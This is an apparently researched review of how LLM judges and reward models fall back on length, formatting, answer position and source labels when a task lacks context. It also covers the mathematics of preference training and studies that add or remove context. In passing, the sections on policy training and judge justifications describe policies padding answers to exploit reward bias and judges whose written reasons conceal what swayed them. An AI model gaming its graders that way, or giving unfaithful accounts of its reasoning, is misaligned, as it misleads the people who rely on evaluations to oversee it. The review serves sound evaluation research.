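# How LLM judges and reward models fall back on length, style and familiarity when a task is underspecified

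## How AI evaluators score answers, and what they lack when a task is underspecified

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or word fragment. Chatbots run on LLMs, and most of what people ask them has no answer key. Developers still need the answers graded so they can compare models and train better ones. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers give much of the grading to other language models. Some of these evaluators are LLM judges, which read grading instructions and write a verdict. Others are reward models, which return only a number.

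LLM judges and reward models both tend to favour longer answers, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes. Length is a surface feature, meaning a property of an answer's form that can vary while the substance stays the same. Other examples are lists, tone and common wording. A surface prior is an evaluator's standing preference for such a feature. It is less clear whether evaluators rely more on surface features when the task gives too little information about what a good answer would be.

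### What a judge receives

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) represents the ordinary LLM judge as a function, verdict = J(x, C), where x is the material to grade and C is the context supplied with it. The judge gathers no further information, so if C omits who asked the question and why, it must grade the material without that information.

Usually, x is a pair of answers, and C is the user's question plus a grading instruction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a widely copied instruction from MT-Bench, a 2023 chat benchmark. Under this instruction, the judge is supposed to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignore the length and order of the answers, and give a verdict of A, B or tie. The instruction doesn't rank these qualities, and one of them, level of detail, is closely related to length, which the judge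 must ignore.

### How a reward model learns its scores

A reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a numeric score. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that computes the score from the model's internal state at the last token. They train it on preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the labels come from human annotators or a prompted LLM. An LLM judge's tendencies can therefore enter a reward model through the labels.

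The Bradley–Terry model connects labels to scores. It assumes that every answer has some positive strength, and that A beats B with probability strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B)). Write each strength as e raised to a score r, and this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability, so a gap of 0 gives 0.50 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data. The loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores and 0.13 for a pair in the right order with a gap of 2. The probabilities depend only on gaps, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes none of them.

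The loss does not depend on why an annotator chose a label. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 training pairs from a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model whose only input was whether each answer had that structure would minimize its loss on those pairs by giving structure a bonus of about 0.64, because σ(0.64) is about 0.655. A real reward model also uses the rest of the answer, so the bonus it learns may be smaller or larger.

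### How scores train a policy

The policy is the language model under training. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the policy from wandering into strange text that happens to score well, developers charge it for moving away from a reference model, normally its own starting point:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference).

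Here x is the prompt and y the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution:

policy(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Because the reward is exponentiated, a small bonus can greatly change how often the policy produces an answer. Suppose the reference model produces two answers equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 0.5 higher merely for its bullet points. The optimal policy then produces the bulleted answer about 1.6 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 148 times as often at β = 0.1. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies,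 as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Best-of-N selection is less sensitive to the size of rewards because it samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the ranking matters.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to remove the separate reward model. Their method trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so the policy can learn any surface pattern in the labels.

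Language models can also measure how predictable a text is. This measure, called perplexity, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and it is lower for more predictable text. If a model gives every token in a sentence probability 1/4, the sentence has perplexity 4. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that automatic metrics used before LLM judges already had spurious correlations with perplexity and length.

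### Where context runs thin

Context is thin, or "underspecified" in researchers' usual term, when the prompt, the criteria and the information about the user together don't determine which answer is better. Context can be missing for several reasons, which often occur together.

Underspecification often starts with the question. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sorted benchmark queries by what they leave open and found that most were open-ended. "What is the best team in the league?" is incomplete because it doesn't name the league. "What is a transformer?" is ambiguous, and a question about the greatest philosopher of the twentieth century is subjective. For some prompts, the task itself can sensibly be read in two ways. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite a request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One model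 introduced itself as a server, and the other printed a command prompt.

Criteria can be just as incomplete. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions cost. Answer B picks one way and stays within twelve words. The rubric has one criterion for each of these four features, so each answer passes two. A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if its criteria are weighted 0.35 each and B's 0.15 each, and B wins by the same margin if the weights are swapped. Because the rubric permits both weightings, it doesn't determine which answer is better.

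Judges may name a winner even when the criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact results for each criterion and a rule to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted. With reasoning off, the models still picked winners in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Some picks stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and all of these favored the answer that won on more criteria. Where the criteria split evenly, four of the six models occasionally named a winner, and it was always the answer shown first. Reasoning nearly eliminated these violations. In a related test, reasoning models broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning could not supply a missing trade-off. Given raw answers and a rubric that didn't say how to weigh the criteria, GPT-6.1 Sol did not state the assumption that decided its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

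Longer rubrics don't always fix this, because their key terms can also be open to interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints" as examples. Different political traditions interpret these terms differently, but the judge has to apply one interpretation.

Evaluators may also lack information about the user. Malaviya and colleagues give the example of asking whether coffee is good for you, where an answer about antioxidants and alertness may serve most people but fail someone with hypertension. Reward models' training data has the same gap, because annotators with different needs label pairs without stating those needs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training merges these hidden differences into a single ranking by Borda count, that is, by each answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. Some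 users disagree about the surface features themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that differing tastes in length figured in 38% and 44% of the disagreements they analysed in two datasets. One pair in their data compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift.

Finally, the two answers may be about equally good. Zhang and colleagues found that when most annotators had called a pair a tie, an LLM judge still named a winner 42.6% of the time in one dataset and 51.9% in the other. Reward models almost always produce a winner, since two real-valued scores are seldom equal. On agreed ties in the first dataset, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.66, against 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. Random error or a surface prior could account for part of that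 0.66.

### A near-tie in numbers

An invented case shows how a small surface prior can decide a comparison. Someone asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A is a plain sentence that includes the adjustment for high altitude. Answer B is a tidy list of times for soft, medium and hard eggs that ignores altitude. Let the evaluator's score gap be a sum:

r(A) − r(B) = quality difference + surface difference.

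The evaluator scores lists higher, which gives A a surface difference of −0.5. If the user has mentioned living at 3,000 metres, A is clearly the better answer, with a quality difference of 2, and wins with probability σ(2 − 0.5) = 0.82. Suppose that without this remark the quality difference drops to 0. A then wins with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.38, which is below 0.5 only because of the list.

In this example, the evaluator's preference for lists stayed at 0.5. Leaving out the remark removed the quality difference, so that preference alone decided the result. This is the constant-weight claim. The stronger, growing-weight claim is that the evaluator puts more weight on the list itself when context is missing. If that moved the surface difference from −0.5 to −1.5, A's chance would fall to 0.18.

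The right fix depends on which claim is true. If the weight on the surface prior is constant, better questions and criteria would restore the quality difference and make the prior mostly harmless. If the weight grows as the task gets vaguer, a bias measured on well-specified tasks would understate the bias on vague ones.

Under both claims, lists win more often when context is removed, so that observation can't show which claim is right. A test that can is to score the same answer written once as prose and once as a list, with the content as close to identical as possible, both with the context and without it. The difference in quality between the two versions is near zero whether or not the evaluator knows about the altitude. If the weight is constant, the prose version gets 0.38 both times. If the weight grows when context is removed, the prose version gets 0.38 with context and something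 lower without it.

The comparison has to use score gaps, or the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)) of a judge's win rate p, because raw percentages mislead. The same surface difference of −0.5 lowers A's win rate from 0.88 to 0.82 when the quality difference is 2, and from 0.50 to 0.38 when it is 0. The bias seems to double, from six percentage points to twelve, although the weight on surface features is unchanged. The added context must also not give a reason to prefer one format. A cook reading from a phone, for example, may have good reason to want a list. Scoring a second pair with a known quality difference also helps. If that pair's gap grows in the same proportion, the evaluator has become more decisive about everything, including lists.

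Most evidence from natural answers does not meet this test. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve LLM judges with human annotators in seven languages. When the annotator called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. A surface prior would have this effect in a near-tie, but the result fits either claim. Across all comparisons, the judges favoured the longer answer in 64.9% of cases and the humans in 60.2%. The difference between 64.9% and 68.7% does not show that judges give length more weight in near-ties, because the overall shares adjust for ties, while the 68.7% covers only cases where the judge named a winner. Mikhailov and colleagues also caution that length and content vary together in their data. A judge that picked the longer answer may have found something in it that the single annotator missed.

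### When form is evidence of quality

Longer answers often contain more information. Hu and colleagues split an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, which tends to grow with length. With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But when the same answer was pasted three times, making it longer without adding information, its win rate fell below 50%, so the judge was evidently responding to more than the word count.

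In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one constructed to be better 99.3% of the time. Human annotators picked the better one 66.9% of the time, so always choosing the longer text would have beaten them. Style can also be a useful cue. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tested judges on pairs of answers to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and found that they did better when the right answer came from the stronger model. The paper hypothesizes that stronger models write more convincingly. Such a cue usually points to the right answer but misleads judges when the weaker model is correct.

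So a surface weight above zero need not be a mistake. If the longer of two answers is better 60% of the time, an evaluator with nothing else to go on should choose the longer one. Independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale, just as quality and surface do in the egg example, so a well-calibrated grader would use a constant weight of the right size. Some growth in that weight could also be reasonable, because length is partly a stand-in for completeness, and a grader who cannot tell what a complete answer would contain has more use for the stand-in. The evaluator errs when it gives the feature more weight than the evidence supports, so Bharadwaj and colleagues compare a model's preference for an altered answer with humans' preference for it, instead of assuming that the right figure is 50%.

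Training a policy against a reward model can also change how well a feature such as length predicts quality. The reward model learns the correlation between length and quality from answers that had not yet been optimized to score well on it. Once the policy is rewarded for length, it can add words without adding information, which begins to weaken the correlation that justified giving length any weight.

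## Giving evaluators the missing context

Researchers can test how missing context affects an evaluator by supplying that context and asking for a second verdict on the same answers. Malaviya and colleagues came closest to this test in 2024. They took their questions from five public collections, mostly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

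GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sorted the benchmark questions mentioned earlier. It could give each of the 3,580 questions several labels, and it labelled 76% open-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete and 2% ambiguous. The 76% overstates the problem, because it includes questions like "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?", for which a standard explanation would satisfy most people who ask. The next step gave a stricter count by requiring three models to agree that a question needed more context. 1,881 questions, or 53%, met that requirement.

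### An invented user for each question

The context consisted of follow-up questions with answers. For a request for a five-day Swiss itinerary starting from Basel, the follow-ups cover budget, favourite activities and travel companions, and each comes with a few possible answers, such as economy, mid-range or luxury. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote up to ten follow-ups per question. The same three models then voted on whether each follow-up mattered, and the researchers kept only those with a unanimous yes vote, about nine per question. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each follow-up so that the answers together described a consistent user.

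Models that vet their own questions may approve too many, so the researchers also asked 251 people to review a sample covering 154 of the original questions. Most reviewers judged about 90% of the answer sets realistic and 75% complete. They found about 76% of the follow-ups important, so the judges later had to take into account some details that most reviewers thought unimportant.

### The same answers with informed judges

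Malaviya and colleagues evaluated three pairs of models under three arrangements. In the standard one, neither the models nor the judges see the context. In "adaptive evaluation", both see it. In "implicit context discovery", only the judges see it. Only implicit context discovery isolates the effect of context on the judges, because the models' answers are the same as in the standard arrangement.

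Five LLM judges voted on each pair of answers, and neither of the two competing models served as a judge. For each pair of models, three people also graded the answers to each of 100 questions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won by majority vote, and the rest are ties.

| Models compared | Graders | No context | Only graders see context | Models and graders see context |
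|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o vs Gemini 1.5 Flash | LLM judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet vs Llama 3.1 405B | LLM judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B vs Jamba 1.5 Large | LLM judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |
| | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

Giving the judges context changed their preferred model in the first pair from Gemini to GPT-4o, although the answers had not changed. The larger win of 68–32 is weaker evidence about the judges, because it also reflects how well GPT-4o tailors an answer to a user compared with Gemini.

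Context barely changed people's verdicts on the first pair. People and judges both preferred Gemini without context, but only people still preferred it with context. In the second pair, the judges were evenly split without context and favoured the model that people liked less once they had it. In the third, context led the judges to favour the model that people preferred. The human percentages come from fewer than 100 questions per pair, so differences of a few points could be noise. The verdicts given with context also aren't necessarily correct.

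The answers in this arrangement were also not written for the user the judges had in mind. In a separate test, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant GPT-4o's default answers were to different kinds of people. It rated them most relevant to Western, high-income, and young or middle-aged users, although human raters agreed only weakly with Gemini about income (a correlation of 0.28). A judge who learns that the user is a retired farmer in Kenya may therefore have to pick the better fit from two answers aimed at someone else.

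The instructions introduce a more serious confound. The prompt that supplied the context also told the judges to check every follow-up against both answers and choose the answer that satisfied more of them. People likewise had to rate each follow-up before choosing. So the judges received a checklist along with the context, as they would with a rubric, and a nine-item checklist leaves few ties. The judges' tie rate fell from 6–8% to below 1%, while people's rose in two of the three pairs. The study did not test the judges with another user's context under the same instruction, which would have shown how much of the swing came from the checklist.

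The gains in agreement are open to the same doubt, because graders who share a checklist will agree more often whether or not it leads them to the better answer. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the average share of votes that matched the majority. With the answers fixed, context raised agreement among LLM judges from 68% to 78% in the first pair, from 64% to 75% in the second and from 73% to 81% in the third. Agreement among people rose by 3 to 5 points, and none of those gains was statistically significant.

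In terms of the egg example, context probably changed the quality difference between the answers. Both the constant-weight and growing-weight claims allow for that, so the win rates don't support one over the other. More comparisons of the same sort wouldn't help. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't show how much of an answer's apparent strength is quality and how much is bias towards some feature of it. On 48 sets of real verdicts, every size of bias the researchers assumed fitted the data equally well.

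### Newer judges and other kinds of context

All of these judges date from 2024, and some surface biases have since shrunk. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for elaborate answers in cheap models and none in frontier ones. The most similar tests on newer judges vary the context, but in other tasks.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested how well 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, classified users' requests as safe or unsafe. One set of 194 requests used slang or referred to events from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. Explanations shuffled between requests made no notable difference, so in this case the improvement came from the information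 itself. Context gave no consistent benefit on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, whose regional terms most of the judges could probably already interpret. The judges' verdicts stayed the same on more than 70% of these requests.

Context had less effect when it contradicted what the judges had learned. Alloula and colleagues gave them altered safety policies, one of which made any mention of sexual content unsafe and any mention of self-harm safe. Across two such policies, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although following the policies would have required changing over 15%. When the researchers kept the definitions but called the two classes "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. They evidently understood the policies, but the word "safe" made them fall back on the definition from their training. This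 prior concerns content, and a preference for bullet points may be easier to override, but the result is a reason not to assume that clearer criteria will make a prior harmless.

A judge that lacks information can also pass a polished but wrong answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system had retrieved passages that gave a price range, but it replied that the passages didn't establish the cost. A judge that saw only this careful-sounding reply found no error in any of three runs. Once it could read the passages, it caught the error. On a benchmark of such errors, giving three judges the source material raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795, where 0.5 is chance. Using judges that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest did not make up for a missing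 source.

Kumar and colleagues also varied the inputs separately, which helps with the checklist problem. Providing the source accounted for the whole gain in errors found, and stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most. Showing the question improved neither. If the same holds for judging preferences, the information and the checklist in the 2024 experiment may have had quite different effects. But adding a plausible document on the wrong subject raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

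Judges may also fail to use relevant context. *PersEvalBench* (2026) gave them a user's full history and asked whether an answer used it too much, too little or appropriately. On 100 scenarios, the best judge identified 63.9% of the answers that used the history too little, compared with 94.4% for two human annotators. Context can even change a verdict without telling the judge anything about the answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges changed their rating of an answer when shown other answers beside it, some raising it and others lowering it.

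### Can the judges' reasons be trusted?

Malaviya and colleagues tested whether context reduces reliance on style by examining the justifications that LLM judges and people wrote with their verdicts. GPT-4o classified these as relying on surface criteria (clarity, conciseness, formatting, tone and length) or content (relevance, correctness, completeness, level of detail and adherence to the context). When graders had context, the share of justifications that relied on surface criteria fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

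This is the study's only result that bears directly on the claim that judges give length and style more weight when context is missing, and it is weak evidence. Judges can cite how well an answer follows the context only when they have context, so providing it adds a content reason and can lower the share of reasons about length and style even if those count for as much as before. A judge that likes long answers may also call them complete, which GPT-4o would classify as a content reason. Some of the follow-up questions asked what length or format the user wanted, so the context itself could justify preferring one format.

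The measure also assumes that the written reasons describe what produced the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this by attaching invented labels to answers and then swapping the labels without changing the text. It used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The labels gave a date (1950 or 2025) or a source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown). GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950, and 42% of the time with the labels reversed, a shift of 30 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 16 points. Neither judge mentioned a label in any justification.

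Source labels mostly mattered more for the stories, which have no factual standard to be judged against. Swapping "human" and "language model" moved GPT-4o's choices by 4 points on explanations and 16 on stories, and Gemini's by 6 and 22. The bias may grow as the task becomes vaguer, but a constant preference would produce the same pattern if the judges found more of the story pairs close in quality. Both judges ran at temperature 0, which makes their output as repeatable as possible, so a label swap should change a verdict only when the preference for the label outweighs the quality gap. The number of changed verdicts therefore depends on how many pairs are close.

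Date labels, however, mattered less on stories, where GPT-4o shifted by 16 points and Gemini by 4. A larger number of close pairs should have increased the effect of every label, so the weight on at least one kind of label must depend on the task. This is sensible, because a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, while a story from 1950 need not be. The result also counts against the simple idea that open-ended tasks strengthen every bias.

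*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Averaged over judges and labels, swapping labels moved verdicts by 23 points on stories and 18 on explanations. The judges' justifications mentioned the label 2% of the time on stories and 10% on explanations. The date label was again the exception, with smaller effects on stories for five of the six judges. Gender and ethnicity labels had small effects in no consistent direction.

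When Qwen3-235B acted as a judge, its justifications did not reliably show what influenced its choices. On stories, swapping "educated" and "uneducated" moved its choices by 74 points, but only 13% of its justifications mentioned education. On explanations, 46% of its justifications mentioned the author's ethnicity, although that label moved its choices by just 3 points. Counting how often a judge mentions each factor would therefore underestimate the influence of education here and overestimate that of ethnicity.

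Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied how labels affect a model's explanation when its verdict stays the same. They showed five small open models pairs of summaries, mostly two paraphrases with the same content, under true, false or decorative labels. Even when a label didn't change the verdict, the wording of the explanation changed heavily, by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any change to the prompt could have caused some of that. How often the explanation leaned towards the label is more informative, and this ranged from about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B to 10% or less for three other models. The study gives no confidence intervals.

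The judges' reversals fit the claim that a label carries constant weight, since little else separates two summaries that say the same thing. Judges that gave a direct verdict after seeing false labels reversed it 76% to 85% of the time when shown the true ones. When they had to quote evidence and commit to it before choosing, they reversed 5% to 22% of the time.

The drop of 5 to 7 points in surface reasons therefore shows only a change in what graders write. The weight they put on length or style may have fallen by more, by less or not at all.

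### Near-ties and the order of the answers

Swapping the order of two answers requires no written reasons and doesn't change either answer. Order is part of the prompt rather than the answer, so it isn't a surface feature. But a constant preference for one position should act much like the preference for lists in the egg example, so a swap should reverse close verdicts and leave clear ones unchanged.

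*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) measured position bias on pairs of similar answers, generated by running GPT-3.5 twice on each question. Most judges favoured the first answer, although they correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical. Later judges still show this bias. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve in 2026 and found that they kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped. The judges chose whichever answer came first in 15.0% of cases and whichever came second in 4.2%.

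Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, related this inconsistency to the quality gap, using 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations. Repeated runs of the same comparison usually gave the same verdict, so chance explains little of the bias. As the constant-weight claim predicts, judges were more consistent when one model was clearly better than the other, though there were many exceptions.

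Shi and colleagues calculated the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts, so it is not independent of the judges' consistency. They took each model's win rate, counted an inconsistent verdict as half a win, and measured the distance from 50%. A judge that reverses every verdict when the answers are swapped gives both models 50% and a gap of zero, however different their answers are. If a judge is consistent on a share c of the pairs, the measured gap can't exceed c/2, so a judge that is consistent 60% of the time can show a gap of at most 30 points. Part of the relationship between consistency and the quality gap therefore comes from how the gap is calculated. A gap based on human ratings would give a fairer test.

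In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the competing summaries similar in length. Four models summarized 200 Guardian science articles, and four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compared the summaries. In the first drafts, the winner and loser differed by 13 to 14 words on average, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. The researchers then had the models revise until nearly every summary was within 10% of a target length. The average difference fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time. One word is unlikely to sway a judge, so the remaining advantage probably comes from something correlated with length, such as which model wrote the summary.

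When the two candidates were nearly equal in length and the judge could not call a tie, swapping their order reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges usually favoured the position next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 stuck with the first position 52 times as often as with the second when the article came first, but with the second position 3.6 times as often as with the first when the article came last. So a position bias measured under one layout may reverse under another.

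Zarei and colleagues interpret position as a fallback for when the judge can't tell the summaries apart. This explanation could still hold even though the reversed and stable pairs were almost equally similar in meaning (0.876 against 0.868 on a standard measure). Similarity is a poor guide to the quality gap, because two summaries can share nearly all their content while one of them gets the main finding wrong. Letting the judges call the summaries equal instead of guessing, combined with a step of reflection on each criterion, cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

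Like the results of Shi and colleagues, this fits a constant preference that decides close cases. The reversal rates come only from the equalized versions, so they can't show whether the preference for a position grew once length no longer distinguished the summaries. A sharper test would repeat the fixed-answer experiment of Malaviya and colleagues with every pair in both orders, and compare the log-odds that a judge chooses the first position with and without the context. If that preference were stronger without the context, after allowing for any general change in how decisive the judge is, the result would support the growing-weight claim without relying on the judge's stated reasons.

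## Reward models scored without the right question

Researchers can also test a reward model by removing the question. If the scores hardly change, the model was grading mostly from the answer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran this test on mathematics problems in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*.

Their reward models learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect rather than from preference pairs, and each model's score estimates the probability that a solution is right. The study used two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two Llama models with 8 billion each. One Llama model is an outcome model, which scores a solution as a whole. The other Llama model and both Skywork models are process models, which score each step, and the researchers used the score of the last step. The problems came from five collections, ranging from the school word problems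 of GSM8K to the competition problems of OlympiadBench.

### Deleting the question

For the main test, a small Qwen model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The smaller Skywork model scored each solution intact, then again after one of four deletions: the question, the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything but the final answer. Xu and colleagues recorded the absolute change in score. Deleting the question generally changed scores least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters less than the reasoning steps.

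The changes are shown as density plots, which are harder to compare than the selection results in the table. For those results, each reward model picked one of eight solutions to each problem. The figures are the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four collections. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model wrote the solutions for the Skywork models, and a much weaker Llama model wrote them for the other two.

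| Reward model | No selection | Full input | No question | Another problem's question | First half of steps cut | Second half of steps cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 64.2 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 29.7 |

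Deleting the question removed between a tenth and two fifths of the models' gain from selection, which is less than one might expect. Still, for the Llama outcome model, deleting the question reduced the gain about as much as deleting either half of the solution. The Skywork results are harder to interpret, because selection adds only about two points there and differences of a few tenths of a point could be noise.

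Worked solutions often restate the question, which is also a confound. If a solution begins "12 boxes with 8 pens each make 96 pens", the reward model still has most of the problem, and deleting the question removes little except the quantity to be found. Removing the question and the opening steps together would have tested this, but the study removed them separately.

The column for another problem's question is the best evidence that these models read the question. A model that ignored it would choose the same solutions whichever question came with them. With the wrong question, three of the four models lost the whole benefit of selection, and the two Llama models did slightly worse than no selection. Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in a question with random ones, which changed the scores more than deleting the question did. They take these results as a sign that reward models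 check whether a text is consistent instead of understanding the problem. But changing the numbers usually makes a correct solution wrong, so a competent grader's score should change too. If the question were missing and the grader could reconstruct it from the solution, it would have no reason to change the score much.

### Swapping in the wrong question

Answers to everyday questions seldom restate the question as fully as mathematics solutions do. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested reward models on such answers, using 519 prompts from HelpSteer2, a collection of answers that people have rated for helpfulness. They rescored each answer under four unrelated prompts from the collection, three new prompts on a related task, and three rewordings of its own prompt. The table gives the average fall in score for the unrelated and related prompts, and the average size of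 the change, up or down, for the rewordings, all in standard deviations of the model's original scores.

| Reward model | Unrelated prompt | Related task | Own prompt, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 3.65 | 1.90 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Reward Llama 8B | 3.60 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| DPA Mistral 7B | 3.37 | 1.77 | 0.12 |
| URM Llama 8B | 3.25 | 2.16 | 0.20 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | 3.16 | 2.16 | 0.18 |
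| Tulu 3 8B | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.14 |

These are large drops. Five of the six models scored an answer higher under its own prompt than under all four unrelated ones at least 94% of the time, and Tulu 3 did so 88% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The prompts alone don't explain this, because when a stock reply ("Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help.") replaced the real answer, the original prompt gave the highest score no more often than chance. LLM judges behaved similarly on HelpSteer, an older collection from the same series. Three open models rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, and their scores fell by 2.1 to 2.9 standard deviations under unrelated prompts.

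An unrelated prompt is easy to detect, however. When context is thin, the evaluator has roughly the right question but is missing a detail, such as that the person boiling eggs lives at 3,000 metres. The closest test in *Poolwise* used prompts that asked for only part of the original request, or for more than it. These prompts lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations, a fifth to a half of the drop caused by an unrelated prompt on the same questions.

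Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also nearly removed the question by replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond". On HelpSteer, they checked whether answers that people rated higher still got higher scores than other answers to the same question. With the right prompt, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a score 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher, depending on the model. With the fixed instruction, the figure was between −0.19 and 0.21. With unrelated prompts, it was clearly negative for three of the six models, so those models tended to give higher scores to answers that people rated lower. Perhaps better answers are more specific to their own question and so fit an unrelated one worse.

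Two of the three models that kept a positive link were trained partly on HelpSteer data, which may have helped them. On HelpSteer2 the link also weakened but stayed positive for all six. Either way, these models lost much more without the question than the mathematics models did, as one would expect if the worked solutions revealed their questions.

In this situation, a constant preference for surface features should start to decide outcomes. With the fixed instruction, scores still varied a good deal between answers, but on HelpSteer the variation had little relation to which answers people preferred. The study doesn't identify what drove the scores instead, so it can't show whether length or formatting had more influence.

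### The part of a score that ignores the question

A reward model's scores can drop sharply under the wrong prompt even if the model doesn't use the question to choose between two answers. Suppose a model subtracts three points from any off-topic answer. If two answers about boiling eggs are paired with a question about tax, both lose three points, so the gap between them, which decides the preference, stays the same.

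Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, used QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, to rescore preference pairs from two of its training datasets under randomly chosen prompts. On average, the gaps between the two answers' scores stayed near their original values. Because the model had trained on these pairs, it may partly have memorized which answer should win. The weakened links to human ratings in *Poolwise* suggest that gaps can change a great deal on other data.

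They attribute this to the data used for Bradley–Terry training, where a given pair of answers typically appears with only one prompt. The model can therefore learn to tell the two answers apart without using the prompt, and it incurs no penalty in training for doing so.

To measure how far this has gone, Mao and colleagues split each reward into two parts that add up to the whole. The prompt-free reward depends only on the answer, and the prompt-related reward is the remainder, which depends on the prompt and answer together. Many splits fit that description, since any function of the answer could be moved from one part to the other. The researchers therefore require the prompt-related part to carry no information about which answer the model prefers when it isn't given the prompt. Subject to that, the part should carry as much information as possible.

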